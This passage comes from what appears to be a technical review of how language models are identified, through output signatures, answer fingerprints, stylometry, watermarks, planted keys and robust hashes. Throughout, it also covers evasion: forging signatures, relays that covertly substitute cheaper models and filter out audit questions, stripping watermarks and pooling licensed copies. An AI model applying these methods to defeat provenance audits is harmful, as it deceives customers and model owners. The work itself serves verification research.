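Someone without the weights has to work out the ellipse from examples. Any ellipse in d dimensions satisfies an equation of the form

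Σ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 1, with i ≤ j in the first sum

The first sum has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients and the second has d, for a total of d(d + 3)/2. Each output gives one equation. For d = 4,096, the forger needs 4,096 × 4,099 / 2 = 8,394,752 outputs, about 2,000 times as many as finding the subspace takes. With fewer outputs, many ellipses fit the data, and the forger can't tell which new points are on the right one.

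Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the outputs would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at gpt-4-turbo's prices.

The forger then has to fit the ellipse, which takes time that grows with the sixth power of the width d, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processors for widths up to 256. From these timings, they estimated that fitting would take about 254 years for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 16,000 years for Llama 3 70B.

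Forgery may be easier than those times suggest. A simpler method treats the coefficients as unknowns in n linear equations, which takes about (2/3)n³ operations, or 4 × 10²⁰ for n = 8,394,752. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second could do this in about seven minutes, although storing the equations would take about 560 terabytes. The simpler method sometimes failed on small models, because real normalisation adds a tiny constant that leaves the points slightly inside the ellipse. That effect shrinks as models grow, but with 8 million unknowns, rounding errors might still make the solution inaccurate. The largest language model whose ellipse the paper reports recovering has a width of 64.

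Forging this signature is expensive but probably within reach of a government or a large company. Finlayson and colleagues call it "forgery-resistant" because they couldn't rule out a shortcut, and they acknowledge that the difficulty falls far short of a cryptographic guarantee. The resistance also disappears once the final layer is public, as it is for every open-weight model. Even without knowing the ellipse, an attacker can save genuine outputs and splice them into text the model never wrote.

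The practical obstacle is access to log-probabilities. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models.

### One-word answers

A verifier who can't see a model's output probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) did this with prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models asked to choose at random favour certain answers, and these differ between models. GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

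The full set has ten tasks, including random letters, colours, animals and coin flips, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Bruckner asked 165 models these 40 questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Each model answered each question 30 times, or 15 times if it was expensive. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the questions. For answer distributions p and q it is

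JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy in bits. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose one model always answers "heads" and another answers "heads" half the time. Their average is 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 0.81 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.31.

On a typical question, two halves of the same model's answers had a divergence of 0.075, and answers from different models had 0.489. Bruckner then set the threshold so that false matches and missed matches were equally common. This equal error rate depends on how many questions the verifier asks:

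| Questions | Requests, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 requests costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents. At an error rate of 7.3%, a match multiplies the odds that the endpoint serves the claimed model by about 13. This is useful for a quick check on one supplier but not for searching a large library.

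The error rate is also likely to be higher in practice, because Bruckner compared answers collected over the same period through the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the chance that a genuine pair scored closer than an impostor pair fell from 97% to 88%. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers' versions of one model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner treats these cases as possible signs of altered models, but they might equally be false alarms caused by the providers' software. The distances alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

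The method recovers ancestry less well. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Writer's Palmyra X5, marketed as the company's own model, was as close to Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B as a typical model is to itself. This similarity is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but an error rate of several percent is too high to justify an accusation.

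Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, since the reasoning changes how the model arrives at its one-word answer.

### What remains when the obvious signals are gone

Longer texts carry more information, but some of it is easy to change, such as headings, bullet points and stock openings. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how much identifying information remains without these features. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained simple classifiers to name the source, which random guessing would get right 12.5% of the time. They then removed signals from the answers step by step and, separately, had a language model paraphrase the originals.

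| Version of the text | Length and layout only | Words and spelling only | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52% | 80% | 81% |
| Without openings and endings | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| Also without formatting | 42% | 72% | 72% |
| Also without capitals and punctuation | 26% | 68% | 67% |
| Full paraphrase of the original | 48% | 68% | 72% |
| Full paraphrase without any of these | 23% | 54% | 56% |

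"All signals" also includes grammatical patterns and a numerical summary of each text's meaning. Layout is the most fragile signal, and word choice is the most robust. Even the last version gives the right answer more than half the time when the text is long, but accuracy falls to about 22% with only the first 50 words.

Accuracy also depends on the task. In a test on new kinds of prompt, the classifier correctly identified the source of 88% of creative texts but only 36% of rewritten ones, presumably because rewriting leaves a model few choices.

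Related models are harder to tell apart. Choosing between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier was right 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet it separated distilled students from their teachers more easily:

| Teacher and student | Accuracy with all signals |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

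Telling the two Mistral models apart by length and layout alone gave 99.3%, so they must write visibly differently. A student model can evidently learn from a teacher without writing like it, so finding that the teacher didn't write a text doesn't rule out that the model that did was distilled from the teacher.

All these results come from forced choices among known models, so the accuracies can't be read as false-match rates.

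### Prompts optimised for one model

The owner of a model can design prompts that identify it better than everyday questions do. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, start with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and pick two tokens. They then use an optimisation program to find a suffix that makes one token slightly more probable than the other and both far more probable than the rest. Unlike planting a key, this method doesn't change the model.

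A small gap between the two tokens helps to distinguish the model, because an unrelated model could easily favour the other token. Each prompt yields one bit, and about 300 prompts make a fingerprint. The verifier measures the share of bits that a suspect model reproduces and compares it with a threshold set from unrelated models.

With text-only access, the method detected 81% to 98% of fine-tuned or quantized descendants, depending on the base model and the kind of change. Its false-match rate was at most 1.5%. The unrelated suspects were all variants of the other four base models in the study, so the hundreds of suspects in the test are not all independent cases.

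Building the fingerprint for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics chip. Checking a suspect model takes about 30,000 requests (100 per prompt), far more than Bruckner's audit.

### Why one model gives different answers

All these methods have to distinguish a change of model from variation in one model's answers. Part of that variation comes from sampling. If a model answers "47" in half of 30 trials, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points, and more requests would reduce it.

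Some randomness remains even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

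When a server groups requests differently, it adds numbers in a different order, which can slightly change the logits. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) explains that a tiny difference in a logit can change which token ranks first when the top two are close. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can diverge completely, a problem that *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes for audits.

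Ronan (2026), in *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, ran the same questions twice through one server at temperature zero. Only 32% of the answers were identical, though 91.7% of the grades matched. In a second study, with another Qwen3 model, moving to a different chip changed 3.8% to 5.0% of the grades, and shuffling the order of requests changed about as many. A server that handled one request at a time reproduced every text, but a customer can't make a busy commercial service handle requests that way.

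*Exact on Paper* (2026) tested common server speedups that would leave every answer unchanged if the arithmetic were exact. These speedups changed graded answers about as often as reordering the requests did. Storing a model's intermediate values in 8 bits doubled that rate, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. A verifier who treats any changed answer as evidence of a different model would therefore accuse many honest providers.

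How much of this variation to ignore depends on the question. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) distinguishes fingerprinting, which is often meant to tolerate small changes, from change detection, which should detect any change. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the model is known and uses numerical differences to identify the hardware and software running it.

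A service can also change a model's outputs by putting a system prompt, a block of text that customers don't see, ahead of every request. Tian found that with such a prompt, every substitute model gave the advertised model's name as its own. Asking a model its name is unreliable even without a system prompt, since DeepSeek's model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

### Fingerprints that pass through a conversation

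Earlier turns in a conversation also change how a model writes. Tian studied a relay that sends the first four turns to the model the customer paid for and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers' software resends the whole conversation with every request, so late turns cost the most. In eight-turn conversations, turns five to eight contained 79% of the input tokens, and switching after turn four reduced the bill by 52% to 61%.

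The substitute continues a conversation in the other model's style and begins to write like it. Tian trained a classifier on text from 11 models and set it to flag about 5% of genuine replies by mistake. The table gives the share of the substitute's replies that it flagged:

| Substitution | In the substitute's own conversation | After taking over | After taking over, with a retrained classifier |
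|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| MiniMax M3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Retraining on conversations with a switch helped least with MiniMax M3, which was not one of the 11 models. An auditor would have to know in advance which substitute the relay uses. The loss also depends on the model being imitated, as the last row shows.

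To find the cause, Tian changed the first four turns and kept the fifth question the same. Having another model paraphrase those turns weakened the effect. Rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute's replies more like the third model's. Only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies appeared earlier in the conversation, so the substitute wasn't simply copying phrases. Some of the effect remained six turns later.

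Auditors can avoid this disguise by asking test questions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the model for random numbers and strings, and estimate what fraction of requests a relay diverts. Tian asked substitute models similar questions in the middle of a conversation and detected the substitution every time.

But the test also wrongly flagged genuine models. Tian set its threshold using new conversations and then ran it on nine genuine models after long ones. It flagged Gemma 3 27B in every session, MiniMax M3 in 53%, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. Asked for a random digit, Gemma gave 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. Bruckner's one-word distributions probably shift in long conversations too, since they also come from fresh prompts.

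Asking only in new conversations doesn't solve the problem, because this relay sends new conversations to the genuine model. The relay could also filter out test questions and send those to the genuine model. In Tian's results, a simple classifier that had seen examples of each type of test question recognised 98% of them and mistook only 1% of ordinary requests for tests. It missed most random-number questions if it had never seen one, but a single example was enough. These results cast doubt on Bruckner's argument that everyday questions are hard to filter out because an auditor can reword them endlessly.

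Factual questions work better. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. Tian's smaller version of that test caught 97% of substitutes after a switch and wrongly flagged 3% of honest sessions. The classifier recognised none of these questions at first, and 40% after one example. The method needs facts on which the genuine model answers consistently, and Tian found only six for OLMo, one of the three models tested.

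### Comparing replies on the same history

The false alarms arise because the reply depends on the conversation and the reference doesn't. Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, collects a new reference for every turn it checks. The auditor sends the same conversation to the official model m times and scores all the replies by how much they resemble that model's usual writing. With L references scoring below the relay's reply and E tying with it, the auditor computes

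u = (L + V(E + 1)) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest, its reply is one more sample from the same model on the same input. As with the p-values of the shuffle test, u is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scoring method.

A single turn gives little evidence. With four references, a genuine reply ranks last one time in five, so a test at the 5% level can detect at most 25% of substitutes. Tian therefore combines several turns with Fisher's method. Suppose four turns give p-values u of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12. None is below 0.05, but −2 Σ ln u = 17.2, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 15.5 for four turns, so the auditor rejects the relay's claim.

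In the main test, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the advertised models, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 honest sessions. After four turns, it detected 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute. A four-turn audit takes 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. If a relay replaces only some replies, the audit needs more turns. In tests on open models with eight references per turn, after eight turns LINEUP caught about 78% of relays that replaced half the replies and 35% of those that replaced a quarter.

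LINEUP doesn't undo the imitation. A fixed threshold detected 77% of substitutes, nearly as many as LINEUP, when Tian set it using honest conversations recorded at the same time and with the same settings. LINEUP doesn't need such recordings, which auditors rarely have. A later analysis of the same sessions compared numerical summaries of whole replies instead of single scores, and detected every substitute with 5% false alarms. Tian had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs testing on new sessions.

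The references have to date from around the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. A relay that knows the scoring method can also generate eight replies and send the one that looks most genuine. This lowered detection from 90% to 78% on open models, at eight times the cost of the substitute's output.

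The choice of score also determines what counts as a different model. With the classifier's score, LINEUP rejected the genuine model with 8-bit weights about as often as expected by chance, so it wouldn't alert a customer who had paid for full precision and was served the 8-bit version. A score based on the exact probability of each reply is stricter, but it rejected the genuine model in every session where only the temperature had changed.

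A much finer check is possible if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, and the verifier compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would have picked. Sharing the seed removes nearly all the sampling noise, so the remaining differences come mostly from rounding. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

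## Identifiers the owner puts into the model

An owner can add a watermark to a model before release. If the owner picks the watermark's secret at random, they can calculate how often an unrelated model would match it. Nobody chooses the properties that make up a fingerprint, so a verifier has to measure how often unrelated models share them. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical watermark as a secret key paired with a message. The key can be a matrix that turns the model's weights into a string of bits, or an input that makes the model give a particular output. Some newer methods hide a statistical pattern in the text a model generates.

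### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, published the first watermark for neural networks. They worked with image classifiers, whose convolutional layers apply many small filters to an image. To read the watermark, the verifier averages one layer's filters, which makes their order irrelevant, and lists the averaged weights as w₁, …, w_M. A secret matrix X has one row of random numbers for each bit of the message. Bit j is

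bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

An unmarked model gives random bits. To get the chosen ones, the owner trains the network with an extra loss term:

E = E₀ + λE_R, where E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)]

E₀ measures errors on the network's normal task, and λ sets how much the watermark counts. A sigmoid function maps the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ to a value yⱼ between 0 and 1, so E_R is small when every sum has the right sign.

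Suppose an owner wants the bits 1, 0 in a layer with three averaged weights:

| | Averaged weights | Sum with row (1, −1, 0.5) | Sum with row (0.5, 1, 1) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, 1 |
| After training | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.1 | 1, 0 |

Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into a layer with 576 averaged weights during training. The classifier's error rate was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the watermark. Editing the weights of a finished network until all the bits were right raised the error rate to 10.57%. Training works because a large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, and the extra term steers it towards one that carries the message. The message must have fewer bits than the layer has averaged weights. With 2,048 bits in a layer with 1,152 averaged weights, the error rate rose to 8.93%.

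All 256 bits survived further training without the extra term. They also survived pruning of 65% of the layer's weights. When 80% were pruned, only two bits were wrong.

Because X is chosen at random, the bits extracted from any model whose weights are unrelated to X behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a false match on all 256 bits is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A verifier who accepts up to 50 wrong bits still has a false-match rate below 10⁻²². These rates hold only if the owner fixed X and the message before seeing the suspect model, since anyone can find a matrix that produces a chosen message from given weights.

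Even when the filters are averaged, a copier can scramble the bits without changing the network's function by reordering the filters of the preceding layer, which rearranges w. To recover the bits, the verifier must first undo the reordering.

Later methods keep the secret projection but change how it encodes the message. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) adapts a technique from image watermarking that reads each bit from where the sum falls on a repeating grid, rather than from the sum's sign. *DICTION* (2022) points out that the reading step is a one-layer neural network, with the secret vectors as inputs, the bits as labels, and the watermarked weights as parameters. Uchida and colleagues had suggested that using a deeper network for this step could remove the limit on the message's length.

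### Secret queries with planted responses

Reading bits from the weights takes white-box access, but a planted key needs only an ordinary query.

Instructional Fingerprinting, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a well-known early method for language models. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tested a version with eight queries that share one response, all random strings. The owner fine-tunes the model until it has memorised the response to each query, and a suspect model matches if it gives that response to at least one of them. Because the queries are random strings, they look nothing like normal traffic, and GPT-5 mini identified them when Gloaguen and colleagues asked it to pick out test queries.

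Ordinary sentences are harder to filter, but pairing them with random responses damages the model. Training minimises −Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all queries xᵢ and responses yᵢ. If the model assigns a response a probability near zero, training has to change the weights a lot to make it the most likely response.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, avoid this by choosing responses that are plausible but unlikely:

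1. Have a language model write the start of an ordinary sentence, 16 tokens long. This is the query.
2. Run the query through the model to be marked and sort the possible next tokens by probability.
3. Set aside the top tokens that together make up at least 80% of the probability.
4. Pick one of the next three tokens at random. This is the response.

If the token probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and so on, the first three add up to 0.85, and the owner picks one of the next three tokens. In one published example, the marked model continues a sentence about majestic mountains and serene oceans with "and everything in between". Across all keys, the original model gave the chosen response an average probability of 1.4%.

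Two safeguards limit the damage further. After each training step, the owner averages the new weights with the original ones, giving the originals a share of 75%. The owner also mixes in text that the original model wrote, so that training preserves its normal behaviour. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 keys in Llama-3.1-8B with and without these safeguards, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers:

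| Responses | Safeguards | Average benchmark score | Keys that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but unlikely | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but unlikely | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of response matters most. The safeguards protect the model's abilities but weaken memorisation, so an owner has to decide how much of each to give up.

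With the new responses, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 keys without significantly lowering the benchmark score, whereas random responses lowered it significantly beyond 256 keys. More than 60% of 8,192 planted keys, or about 5,000, survived fine-tuning. Owners need many keys because a copier who learns a key from one dispute can block it afterwards.

A system prompt can also stop some keys from working. In one test, it cut the share of correct responses from 99% to 55%, but planting the keys together with a variety of system prompts brought the share back to 98.5%.

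Gloaguen and colleagues got much worse results with the same scheme. They planted up to 1,024 keys in each of three models and fine-tuned each model in six ways, but reliably detected the keys in only one of the 18 cases. Stricter scoring can't be the only reason, because a model that still gave 77% of its responses would pass any reasonable test. They worked with instruction-tuned models, while Nasery and colleagues mostly used a base model, and other training settings may have differed too. An owner should therefore test whether the keys survive fine-tuning before releasing a marked model.

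### The chance that an unrelated model passes

Suppose an unrelated model gives the expected response to any one query with probability p, and the answers are independent. The probability of at least k matches in n queries is then

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n.

| Rule | p = 1/3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
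| At least 1 of 8 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.0016 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At least 10 of 20 | 0.09 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The rule "at least 1 of 8" is safe only for responses like random strings, which an unrelated model would almost never produce. Natural-looking responses require more queries and a higher threshold.

In the scalable scheme, the owner doesn't have to estimate p from other models. Because the owner picks each response at random from three tokens, any model that developed independently of the keys has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the right one. Nasery and colleagues combine this with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of independent events strays from its average:

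P ≤ exp(−(2/n)(k − n/3)²)

With 1,024 keys, a threshold of 426 matches keeps the false-match rate below one in a million. A model that still gives 77% of the planted responses has 788 matches, and the upper bound on the false-match rate at that count is below 10⁻¹⁶⁹. The true rates are probably even lower, because most of the unmarked public models tested gave most of the planted responses a probability below 0.1.

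These numbers depend heavily on the queries being independent. Suppose the rule is "at least 10 of 20" with p = 0.1, but the 20 queries are two questions, each in ten wordings that a model answers alike. An unrelated model then passes if it matches on either question, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 instead of the 7 × 10⁻⁶ for independent queries.

A model can also match several planted responses for a single reason other than copying. One planted key pairs the question "What is the official language of Germany?" with the response "Deutsch". If an owner planted many responses like that, a model set up to answer in German might match them all. Drawing each response separately at random prevents this, but only while the keys stay secret. If a developer's training data included a published list of the keys, the developer's model could match them without having any copied weights.

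### Statistical patterns in the model's answers

A text watermark spreads a weak signal over many words. In the red–green method, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step. The text-generation software raises the logits of green tokens by a fixed amount, and someone who knows the key can count the green tokens in a text. But a person who downloads the model can run it without that software.

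The signal therefore has to go into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model can learn from a watermarked teacher to produce watermarked text, but that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermark.

Gloaguen and colleagues use the same signal to identify a model instead of a text, and confine it to one subject or language, such as French. For French text, they train the model to match the probabilities that the red–green software would produce from the original model. For other text, an extra loss term keeps any token's probability from rising above its original value.

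To test a service, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French and joins the answers, each up to 200 tokens long. If unmarked text has a share γ of green tokens and the answers have a share g among N tokens, the basic test computes

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/N)

Suppose γ is 25% and a weakened watermark raises the share to only 28%. For a single answer of 200 tokens, z is about 1, which is too low to indicate a watermark. For 200,000 tokens, z is 31. The owner of a model can keep asking questions until the signal is clear, but someone checking a student's essay can't collect more text.

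Counting repeated phrases would count the same coincidence several times, so the test removes duplicates and adjusts the formula for the variance. The test costs about $0.20 at GPT-5's prices. Every marked model matched, even after fine-tuning on French conversations, and none of the three unmarked models did.

The average benchmark score changed by at most one percentage point. The score on the French benchmark fell by one to three points, and the smallest model's programming score fell from 37% to 31%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the drop in programming to small models being generally fragile during fine-tuning. The method also depends on keeping the chosen subject secret, though a service that blocked every question in French would lose customers.

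### Watermarks that come with proofs

Some methods for open-weight models come with proofs for part of what is claimed about them. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds a small, secret random number to each token's bias, a constant that the final layer adds to the token's logit. Tokens with a large positive number appear slightly more often, so the verifier adds up the secret numbers of all the distinct tokens in a text and checks whether the total is high.

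According to the proof, an attacker who removes the watermark also ruins the model. The proof relies on the attacker not knowing in which direction the owner moved the biases. With tens of thousands of tokens, nearly any change the attacker makes points mostly in other directions, so undoing the watermark takes a far larger change than adding it did. In an experiment, by the time the strongest attack cut the detection rate to 50%, text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

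The proof makes three important assumptions:

- The attacker's best guess about the original biases follows a normal distribution centred on the marked ones.
- The attacker changes only those biases.
- The text is varied enough to contain many tokens that could easily have been different.

The first assumption fails for many real models. *OpenMarkX* (2025) notes that many open models have no biases in the final layer, so added ones are easy to find and remove. An attacker who knows the original biases were all zero can delete the watermark and recover the original model exactly.

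Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, hide normally distributed noise ξ, with standard deviation s, in the weights of a single feed-forward layer. To test a text, the verifier computes the gradient g, which gives the direction in which changing those weights would make the text more probable. If the noise helped to produce the text, ξ and g should point in similar directions. The score is

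ψ = (ξ · g) / (s‖g‖)

For example, if ξ/s is (1, −1, 2) and g is (2, 0, 1), then ψ = 4/√5 ≈ 1.79, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

The score of any text written without knowledge of ξ follows a standard normal distribution, so the p-value is exact, like that of the shuffle test. The proof that the test will detect marked text is much weaker, because it assumes a simplified language model. *MarkTune* (2025) adds further training to improve the balance between detection and text quality.

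An owner testing a service can combine many answers by adding up their gradients and computing one score, which keeps the p-value exact. Combining a separate p-value for each answer with Fisher's method would be a mistake, because the method assumes independent tests and every test here uses the same ξ.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a method that lacks such a guarantee but detects marked text more often. It adds a matrix to the final layer that favours one of several secret lists of tokens, depending on the context. The verifier computes how much more probable a text is under the marked model than under the original. At a false-match rate of 1%, OpenStamp detected 99.8% of marked 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, compared with 99.4% for the method with random biases and 84.6% for GaussMark.

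OpenStamp's score doesn't give a p-value, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on who wrote the text, so the owner has to calibrate it on examples, as with a fingerprint. Detection also depends on the choice of questions. After the model was fine-tuned on instructions, Bakshi and colleagues still detected the watermark in every news text but in only 70% of the answers to instructions. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026) derives limits on how much the evidence from an OpenStamp detector can change when someone modifies the released weights.

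### Choosing where to put the watermark

| | Bits in the weights | Planted keys | Pattern in answers on one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights | Text answers | Text answers, about 1,000 of them |
| Capacity shown | 256 bits in 576 averaged weights | 24,576 keys | One yes-or-no signal |
| Harm measured | None to the classifier's accuracy | Small at 1,024 keys, larger with random responses | Up to 3 points on French tasks |
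| False-match rate | Exact, from the random matrix | Upper bound, from the random responses | Approximate, from the z-test |

An owner can use more than one of these identifiers. Bits in the weights can carry a long message, such as a licence number, while planted keys or a pattern in the answers can provide the first evidence against a service that hides its weights.

The owner has to add all three before releasing the model. OpenStamp also can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, because anyone could subtract them from the marked weights and recover the secret matrix.

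### Separate marks for licensed copies

An owner who gives a model to several companies may want to know which of them leaked it. Uchida and colleagues suggested fine-tuning each copy to carry a different message. Two of the companies could then average the weights of their copies. Because the verifier's sums are linear in the weights, the averaged model's sums are the averages of the two copies' sums. Bits that match in both copies stay the same, and the others come out more or less at random.

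With random 256-bit messages, two copies agree on about 128 bits. The averaged model matches each culprit's message on those bits and on about half of the rest, for a total of about 192. It matches an innocent licensee's message on about 128, give or take 8. The owner could therefore still identify both culprits if they only averaged their copies.

Planted keys allow a different kind of pooling. If every copy had its own keys, three licensees could avoid ever giving a planted response by running their copies side by side and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagreed. Nasery and colleagues prevent this by giving each key to each copy independently with the same probability q. When a suspect service gives a planted response, every copy that contains the key gets a point, and the copy with the most points is the likely source.

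The main test used 2,048 copies and at least 2,048 keys, and each copy had a probability q = 0.243 of containing any given key. With 2,048 keys, each copy contains about 498. If one licensee leaks its copy unchanged, that copy scores about 498 points and any other copy scores about 121 (498 × 0.243).

If three licensees pool their copies, they share about 2,048 × 0.243³ ≈ 29 keys. All three copies agree on those queries, so the service gives the planted response and each culprit scores 29. An innocent licensee would have to hold all 29 keys to tie with them, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸.

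The culprits can make themselves harder to identify by deliberately giving some responses that only one of them has, which also adds points for innocent copies. Even against the best such strategy, the owner nearly always identified a culprit in simulations with more than 2,048 keys. The method is only guaranteed to find one member of the group, not all of them. The guarantee also assumes that the group gives an answer whenever its copies agree on it, so it doesn't cover a service that sends suspicious queries to another model.

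Larger groups are much harder to catch. For a group of K licensees, the number of keys that guarantees success grows in proportion to 2ᴷ · Kᴷ⁺¹, which is about 25 times as large for four licensees as for three. The total number of licensees hardly matters, because the number of keys grows only with its logarithm. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small, since running K copies of a model for every query costs K times as much.

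They did not test pooling together with fine-tuning. If each of the three copies separately lost 23% of its keys, all three would still agree on about 13 keys (29 × 0.77³). The chance that a particular innocent licensee holds all 13 is about 10⁻⁸, so the owner could probably still find a culprit, but could tolerate far fewer false leads from the group.

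## Turning a noisy measurement into an exact identifier

A fingerprint changes slightly whenever someone modifies the model, so most methods compare fingerprints by a similarity score. An exact string that is the same for the original and its copies would have some uses that a score doesn't.

Converting a noisy measurement into an exact string would make it faster to search for matching models. Zeng and colleagues report that AWM takes up to 30 seconds to compare two models on an Nvidia 3090 chip. At that speed, comparing one suspect with all 3.19 million models on Hugging Face could take three years, whereas a database can find an exact string among millions almost instantly. A publisher could also sign the string. If quantizing the model doesn't change the string, the signature would still apply afterwards, unlike a signature on the file's hash. Software could use the string as a cryptographic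 key, for example to encrypt licence documents so that only someone who has the model can read them.

### Hashes that change only a little

A robust hash is a short string of bits that changes little when the model changes little. A verifier compares two hashes by computing their Hamming distance, the number or share of positions where they differ. Researchers borrowed the idea from image search, where it helps find altered copies of a picture.

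Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, compute a 484-bit hash for image classifiers:

1. Keep the sixteenth of the weights with the largest absolute values, because pruning removes small weights first.
2. Put them in one list and cut the list into equal segments.
3. For each segment, compute the skewness (how lopsided the distribution of weights is) and the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are).
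4. Add 21 numbers that describe the architecture, such as each layer's share of the weights.
5. Round every value to one of a fixed number of levels, and write the levels in binary.
6. Combine the bits with a secret key.

Yang and Chen count two networks as a match if the distance between them is below 0.32. Architecture accounts for a fifth of that distance. They tested eight networks, and every pair was between 0.35 and 0.51 apart. Fine-tuned copies and copies with less than 70% of their weights pruned stayed below the threshold. Computing a hash took about a second on a desktop processor.

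An earlier hash, which measures how far the weights depart from a normal distribution, failed the same fine-tuning test. But Yang and Chen trained the networks in a way that violates the hash's assumptions, so the comparison favours their method.

The test may have a weakness, because distilled students also matched their teachers, even though students normally inherit no weights. These students had the same architecture as their teachers, so a separately trained network with that architecture might match too. The results don't rule this out, because all eight unrelated networks had different architectures.

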